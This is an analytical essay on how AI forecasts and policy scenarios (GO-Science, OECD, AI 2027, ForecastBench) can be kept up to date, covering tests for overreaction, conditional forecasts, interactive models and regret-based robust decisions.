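Some medical researchers now write living reviews, which they update continually. They search for new studies at short intervals, often every month, and add them under rules set at the start. The question and methods stay the same, and each version is numbered. They also report searches that found nothing, so readers can tell a conclusion that has held up from one that nobody has checked.

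This works well for a question like whether a drug prevents strokes, because new trials measure the same thing as the old ones. It would be harder for a scenario, where a new fact can change the plot. But scenario writers could still copy the habit of reporting when they have checked and found no reason to revise. If GO-Science had published a note in the summer of 2024 to say that it had looked again at its scenarios and still thought all five plausible, the note would have been useful to a department and quick to write.

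Frequent updating can also produce false alarms. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. If a team repeats the test after each of ten equal batches of new data, the chance of at least one significant result rises to about 19%. Teams that run living reviews can correct for this by using stricter thresholds. Forecasters who change their dates after every new AI model have the same problem but usually don't correct for it.

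### Telling learning from overreaction

Large, frequent changes in a forecast can mean that the forecaster is learning quickly or reacting to noise. Economists have a test that can help tell these apart. It concerns a Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure how much a forecaster's probability moves by summing the squares of its changes. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

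The proof is short. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. A Bayesian can't expect q to be higher or lower than p on average, since otherwise it would make sense to move today. The expected value of q is therefore p, and so

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected reduction in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The two are equal for one step, and adding up the steps gives the result for any number of them.

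If a forecaster's probability for an event goes from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.6, then to 0.4, the movement is 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.17. Uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The movement is 17 times what that reduction would justify on average, which looks like overreaction.

One such path is weak evidence that a forecaster overreacts, however, because the rule holds only on average. Even an ideal Bayesian forecaster sometimes receives evidence that points one way and then the other. If news arrives in many small pieces until the question is settled, a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has about a 24% chance of going down to 0.3, back up to 0.6 and down again to 0.4 at some point. (The chances of the three swings are 5/7, 1/2 and 2/3.) The test becomes informative with dozens of questions, provided they are not all about the same few developments.

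It can also detect the opposite mistake. If a forecaster goes from 0.5 to 1 in five equal steps, the movement is only 0.05, while the reduction in uncertainty is 0.25. This steady drift suggests that the forecaster reacted too little each time, because after two or three steps in the same direction the next one was predictable. Since most forecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years, many of their probabilities may well have drifted in this way.

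Revising too much and revising too little are both common mistakes, and the same person can make both. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI, forecasters who revise after every benchmark result will usually revise too much, and they will revise too little when something important happens. Waiting for several results before revising would help with the overreaction but not the underreaction.

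The test needs the probability of a fixed event, such as "an AI will pass this exam before 2030". It doesn't work with median dates, because they can move even if the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The median is then always about three years away, so each year that passes without the milestone moves the median date a year later, even though the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed.

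Equal changes in a median date can also reflect very different changes in belief. If a forecaster gives each year around the median a 5% chance, moving all the dates two years later lowers the probability that the event happens by a fixed deadline by about 10 percentage points, a movement of 0.01. If each of those years has a 20% chance, the same shift lowers it by about 40 points, a movement of 0.16.

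This is why nobody can use the test on the AI Futures Project's table of revisions, which lists median dates for more than one milestone. Forecasters could easily make their records testable by choosing a few events with fixed definitions and deadlines, and giving a probability for each in every update. Shifts in probability that come from changes in modelling would count as movement too, because a Bayesian would have allowed from the start for the possibility that the model was wrong.

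### Whether AI forecasters can keep projections current

Revising forecasts often would take much less work if AI could do it. The best-known comparison with people is ForecastBench, which asks AI systems for probabilities of future events and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. The models can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet. About half of the score comes from questions that a program generates from data such as share prices, and the rest from questions on prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

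In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. AI had matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May. Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which need more judgement about one-off events.

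"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim, because there may have been too few results to find a difference. The human forecasts are also old. The institute collected them in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, which is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is correct. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

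ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each platform question, so a system can score well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis from August, covered 527 forecasters and found that 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. They may be equal on these questions partly because both stay near a price that other people have set. An AI that depends on a market price can't help with a question that has no market.

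Metaculus runs a different comparison in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the human results are never out of date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot, but bots took four of the top ten places, up from one in the spring.

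Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary forecasting questions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but had changed that view by August 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents then held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, though de Neufville had by then begun working with an AI forecasting company.

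Projections about AI need answers to harder questions. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest time horizons, and a system that is accurate about next month may forecast 2030 poorly. Scenario authors also need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to employment if AI progress stalled. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

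AI systems also seem to be bad at forecasting AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. Some experts doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast, and one unlikely event is weak evidence that it is. But the human forecasters have underestimated AI progress repeatedly, and an AI system that learns from their forecasts and copies market prices may well make the same mistake.

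For now, these systems are probably best used to watch signposts. An AI could estimate every week how likely it is that an open-weight model will match a particular closed one by a given date, and alert the owner of the trigger if the probability jumps. If a person needs only half a day to check each update, the interval formula with k = 3 gives an interval of about two and a half weeks. The published scenarios could stay the same in the meantime, so readers would still have a stable reference.

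The weekly estimates would also provide data for the overreaction test. A system that forecasts 300 fixed events every week produces 300 paths, far more than a human team could manage. If the average movement of these paths were well above the average reduction in uncertainty, the team would know to wait before acting on a sudden jump. The team couldn't check the forecasts' accuracy until the events resolved, but it could start checking for overreaction within a few months.

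## How to design scenarios that outlast their details

Authors can revise their scenarios less often if the scenarios stay useful when the details change. GO-Science's two sets are a good test of how to do this, because an annex to the 2026 set matches each new scenario with its nearest predecessor from 2023.

### Outcomes instead of models

In the 2026 set, GO-Science deliberately describes outcomes in 2030 instead of tracking advances in individual models, which it warns "could soon be outdated". The outcomes include which kinds of mental work people still do better than AI, and what that changes in the real world. "Slow Burn" doesn't name a single AI model. GO-Science describes the speed of adoption through historical comparisons. In "Slow Burn", businesses take up AI about as quickly as they once took up electricity. The comparison is with the internet in "Open Frontier" and with smartphones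 in "Augmented Growth". These comparisons will be as easy to understand in 2029 as they are today, whereas a comparison with GPT-4 already needs explaining.

| 2023 scenario | Nearest scenario in 2026 | Changes in score listed in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
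| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

GO-Science kept the method and, with small adjustments, the five critical uncertainties. After comments from peer reviewers, it made job loss a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It rewrote every narrative but kept many of the themes.

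GO-Science could have made some of these changes in 2023, because they have little to do with age. It merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped. It added "Augmented Growth", in which AI is highly capable but hasn't replaced most workers, to better balance risks and opportunities. "AI Disappoints" is the scenario that has clearly aged. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", since businesses could find new uses for existing systems even without radical improvements.

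"AI Disappoints" also shows that avoiding model names isn't enough. AI agents made its claim that AI in 2030 would struggle with multi-step tasks outdated within three years, even though the claim described an outcome. Outcomes defined by what AI can't do go out of date about as fast as AI improves. Outcomes for organisations seem to last longer, because organisations change more slowly. About one in four UK firms used AI in early 2026, and in "Augmented Growth" about half have adopted it by 2030. That figure could stay plausible for years, however much AI improves.

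The scores go out of date sooner than the text. GO-Science sets the ends of each scale relative to the present, so a capability score of 1 now means AI that is substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. If a department found in 2025 that its plan worked up to a capability score of 3, it can't apply that result to the new set. The annex also mistakenly gives "Slow Burn" an access score of 2, while the scenario itself gives 3.

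Hobbs and colleagues score their scenarios on a fixed scale, the OECD's capability indicators. These rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, and 5 always means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. But the scale is coarse. The scenarios in which progress stalls and in which it slows differ by one point on four of the abilities and match on the other five.

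### Whether the lowest scenarios are still possible

A set of scenarios should hold up better against surprises if it covers a wide range of outcomes. In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues judged that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and the experts they consulted agreed. They listed reasons for and against the scenarios and looked for historical parallels. A stall would resemble what happened to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

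In the stalled scenario, the best AI of mid-2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues made this concrete by doubling the time horizons METR had already measured, which gave 50% horizons of four hours for software engineering and three hours for mathematics.

The four-hour figure was out of date by the time the OECD published it. METR's estimate for the best model in February was 12 hours, and even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the four hours at which AI was supposed to stay until 2030.

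The slowing scenario, the OECD's second-lowest, may not have lasted much longer. In it, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and the software horizon reaches two days by mid-2030. A horizon of two hours in autumn 2025, with a first doubling of seven months, would grow to about 50 hours by then, so a "day" probably means 24 hours of work. If the horizon doubled every four months, the 12 hours of February 2026 would have grown to about 68 hours by December. Nobody has a reliable measurement at that length, but in June GO-Science was already mentioning early signs of weeks-long tasks. In software, AI has probably reached the scenario's mid-2030 level more than three years early.

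Progress could still stall, but it would now have to do so at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that making models larger might stop improving them, that developers might run out of computing power or data, or that investors might withdraw. Any of these could still happen in 2027, so the numbers in the stalled scenario need updating more than its story does. Writers who want such a scenario to last could define it as a future in which AI stays roughly as it is when someone reads the document.

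GO-Science's range starts higher, because progress in its two lowest scenarios doesn't stall and slows only after 2028. Events in 2026 can't contradict that date, but it fits badly with the capabilities GO-Science describes. AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take people "days" if progress slows, and tasks that take a month or longer if it continues. Yet even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end of 2028. AI in the slow scenarios would therefore pass the one-month mark before the slowdown began.

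GO-Science may have meant tasks that AI completes reliably. The 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a doubling time of about seven months, it would be about 70 hours, or nine working days, by the end of 2028, which fits the lowest scenarios. But with a doubling time of four months, it would be nearly 900 hours. Those scenarios are consistent only if the doubling time returns to about seven months or progress slows well before 2028.

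The two organisations' ranges also support each other less than they seem to, because GO-Science cites the OECD paper and names its lead author, Hobbs, among the outside experts it thanks for advice or review.

### What the mathematics results changed

In GO-Science's lowest capability level for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Within four months after GO-Science published this, results in mathematics had put it in doubt.

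On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of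 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

GO-Science could defend its wording by pointing to the word "autonomously". Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People also chose the problems OpenAI's model worked on. Even if progress slows, GO-Science expects AI to outperform experts in "verifiable domains". These are fields where a computer can check the answer, and GO-Science's glossary includes parts of mathematics. A future in which AI proves famous theorems but can't run a research programme in biology would still fit the lowest level fairly well.

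But GO-Science's examples of verifiable fields in which AI leads under slow progress are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. It adds mathematics only in the trajectory where progress continues. GO-Science also describes the AI of the slow trajectory as limited at producing novel insights, and the Riemann proof, which people had failed to find for 167 years, surely contains some. OpenAI's results are less famous but harder to reconcile with GO-Science's wording, because a single prompt leaves little room for guidance. Choosing a problem is part of research, but mathematicians often work on problems that others posed, and we still consider the proofs their own.

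The lowest level still seems right for laboratory science and for work that no computer can check, but it no longer holds for mathematics. A small edit, such as adding "outside fields where a computer can check the result", would fix it.

A small edit wouldn't fix the OECD's stalled scenario, in which AI can do "some university level mathematics". Hobbs and colleagues included a variation called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which theorem-proving systems advance while everything else stalls, but AI in that variation can't link tasks together to pursue a larger goal over a long period, as agents now do. They put better agents in another variation, in which AI struggles to think of anything new. In 2026 both kinds of progress happened together. Authors who build a range of scenarios by changing one ability at a time can easily miss such combinations.

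### Stating the conditions

A forecast can also fail because of politics. If governments agree to slow AI down, a milestone may arrive years after the forecast date even if the forecaster was right about the technology.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for this. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its authors explicitly assumed that nobody would intervene. The group then decided to make all its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, which it thought more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

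Readers can turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one by adding their own view of politics:

P(milestone) = P(milestone | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(milestone | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. A reader who thinks a slowdown is 25% likely gets 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or about 48%. If a treaty then looks likely and the reader raises the chance of a slowdown to 75%, the result falls to about 23%. The forecaster's published 60% is still current.

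A conditional forecast suits a group that wants to prevent what it forecasts. In July 2026, Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and colleagues called for an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen wanted the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If governments took this advice, an unconditional forecast of 2027 would look like a failure even though the warning had worked. A conditional forecast wouldn't be proved wrong, but events would never test it, so the group wouldn't find out whether it had been right.

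The condition also has to be precise enough for people to agree on whether it held. In August, Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In November, they assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a weaker condition. If investors lost confidence and companies cancelled their data centres, AI development would slow, but not deliberately. The August forecasts would then no longer apply, but the November ones still would, and they would count as wrong if the milestones came late.

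### Letting readers change the inputs

Authors can also publish the model behind a forecast so that readers can update it themselves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, which readers can try on an interactive website. Since August 2026, they have also been able to choose whether time horizons, coding uplift or revenue sets the date of the Automated Coder, and to compare the authors' own inputs. A reader who disagrees with Kokotajlo about the doubling time can enter another one and see how the date changes.

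Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shows that a model can last much longer than its results. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website Epoch AI built for it, which has a "playground" where users can enter parameters. The original date of 2040 became outdated, but the model was still useful with newer data.

Changing the inputs doesn't help if the model itself is wrong. Until August, the AI Futures Model treated the present rate of progress as if people were producing it without help from AI. This approximation had been harmless, but as AI began to contribute to research, it made the forecast date for the Automated Coder too early. The August update had to correct the code, because no choice of inputs would have removed the mistake. It also added a simulation of the time it takes to train a new model, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

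Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Halstead's group publishes such adjustments separately from the model's output, so a reader can accept the model and reject the judgement, or the reverse.

Epoch AI considers the numerical predictions of GATE, its model of the economic effects of automation, much less reliable than the general patterns the model produces. It warns users that some combinations of inputs give meaningless results, and suggests changing the inputs slightly when a result is surprising. If a tiny change produces a very different result, the cause may be a fault in the calculation.

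### Decisions that do well in every scenario

A department doesn't need to know which scenario is right if it can find a policy that does reasonably well in all of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a systematic way to look for one, called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise the policy to cope with them, and test it again. GO-Science's stress tests are a simpler version with five futures.

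A common way to compare policies is by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario. In the invented example below, a department has to decide how much of its casework to hand over to AI. Each cell gives the net benefit in millions of pounds, followed by the regret in brackets. If progress takes off, full automation does badly because the systems, like those in GO-Science's "Take-Off", can't be trusted.

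| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present staff | 50 (0) | 20 (70) | 30 (10) | 70 |
| Introduce AI in stages | 35 (15) | 60 (30) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Automate at once | −20 (70) | 90 (0) | 20 (20) | 70 |

Introducing AI in stages is the best policy in only one scenario, but it is never more than £30 million worse than the best. Automating at once loses £20 million under slow progress, and would have to gain more than £20 million there before its largest regret fell below £30 million. A decision can therefore remain sound even if the scenarios behind it contain quite large errors.

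The choice may change if a whole scenario is dropped. Without the slow-progress scenario, the largest regrets for the three options are 70, 30 and 20, so the department should automate at once. Without the continued-progress scenario, they are 10, 15 and 70, so it should keep its present staff. Only the take-off scenario could be dropped without changing the choice.

The Department of Health and Social Care left out two scenarios when it adapted the 2026 framework, according to GO-Science, and used only the three with the most capable AI. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the question was how the UK would deploy and govern it. This saved work and focused the exercise on the futures that would put most pressure on the health service. But both omitted scenarios include a market correction in 2028, and in one of them, "Slow Burn", many start-ups collapse and public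 opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. A hospital that depended on a small AI company would want to have tested its plans against that scenario.

Keeping a scenario that can no longer happen is also a mistake. The regret rule gives every scenario the same influence, however unlikely. If the department thought a take-off had a 20% chance, automating at once would have a higher average benefit than going in stages as long as slow progress had less than about a 24% chance. But if the slow scenario was a plateau at the 2025 level, which events have ruled out, the department would be choosing the cautious policy because of an impossible future. Robust decision making reduces the need for accurate forecasts, but somebody still has to check that each scenario is possible.

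### Breadth against detail

Broad scenarios usually last longer than detailed ones, partly because they are harder to prove wrong. The OECD's four scenarios have AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating, and unless AI gets worse, one of those labels will always fit. Readers could tell that the stalled scenario was out of date only because Hobbs and colleagues had attached numbers to it.

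Readers learn most from a prediction when people with different views of the future disagree about it. Suppose a reader thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who expects rapid progress and one who expects slow progress. Both expect AI to be better in 2030 than it is now, so the reader won't learn which of them is right when that happens. They might disagree, though, about the projection in *AI 2027* that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Say the first forecaster gave it a 50% chance and the second 10%. The reader's confidence in the first would then rise from 50% to 83% if the projection came true, and fall to about 36% if it didn't.

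Lifland defends detail on similar grounds in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Vague statements are more likely to be true, Lifland says, but working through specific hypotheses is valuable even if each one is unlikely. Lifland also explains why a realistic scenario has to contain some improbable events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story built only from the most likely next steps will never include it, even though there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few such events.

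Working out the details of a scenario can expose problems that a summary would hide. The authors tried to write a hopeful ending in which companies and governments took as long as they needed to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a version that seemed realistic. The published ending assumes that a slowdown of a few months is enough. Detail also gave the group a new way to forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo could estimate the pace of real progress in 2026 only because the scenario made many claims that could turn out to be false.

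In Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027*, a reviewer who also expected fast progress objected that a concrete story can't show how uncertain its authors are. Lifland's 80% interval for the time needed to make AI coders cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years, but in the story they arrive in March 2027. The reviewer thought they could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035, and that the scenario read like a "backwards rationalisation" of a conclusion the authors had already reached.

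Each uncertain detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely to be right. If a story contains ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of the claims it contains. *AI 2027* included two endings to guard against overconfidence, but Lifland says that many readers still focused on the year in the title.

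The reviewer was right that one story can't express a range. But the detail in *AI 2027* makes it possible to check both the scenario and the review, which would have been much harder with a vaguer scenario. The reviewer called the scenario's revenue assumptions aggressive and its $100 billion forecast for 2027 flimsy. Revenue has since run well ahead of the scenario, so that objection has held up poorly. The reviewer also argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit AI coders, and that they would make research between 20% and three times faster, not five times. That objection is still serious, since Tadepalli raised a related point about experimental compute in November.

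Authors can make a detailed scenario easier to maintain by keeping its dates separate from its plot. Lifland says the team could adjust its figures for computing power without changing much else, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. They therefore kept 2027, even though Kokotajlo's median had moved later before publication. If they had dated events by the number of months after the first Automated Coder, they could have changed that one date and left the text alone. Fixed events such as elections would still have caused difficulties, but resolving them would probably have taken less work than a full rewrite.

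Several detailed scenarios by people who disagree would cover a range of possible futures and still make claims that anyone can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped for this and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to *AI 2027*. Some people submitted scenarios, but Lifland found them less exciting than the team had hoped. That isn't very surprising, since *AI 2027* took more than a year to write.
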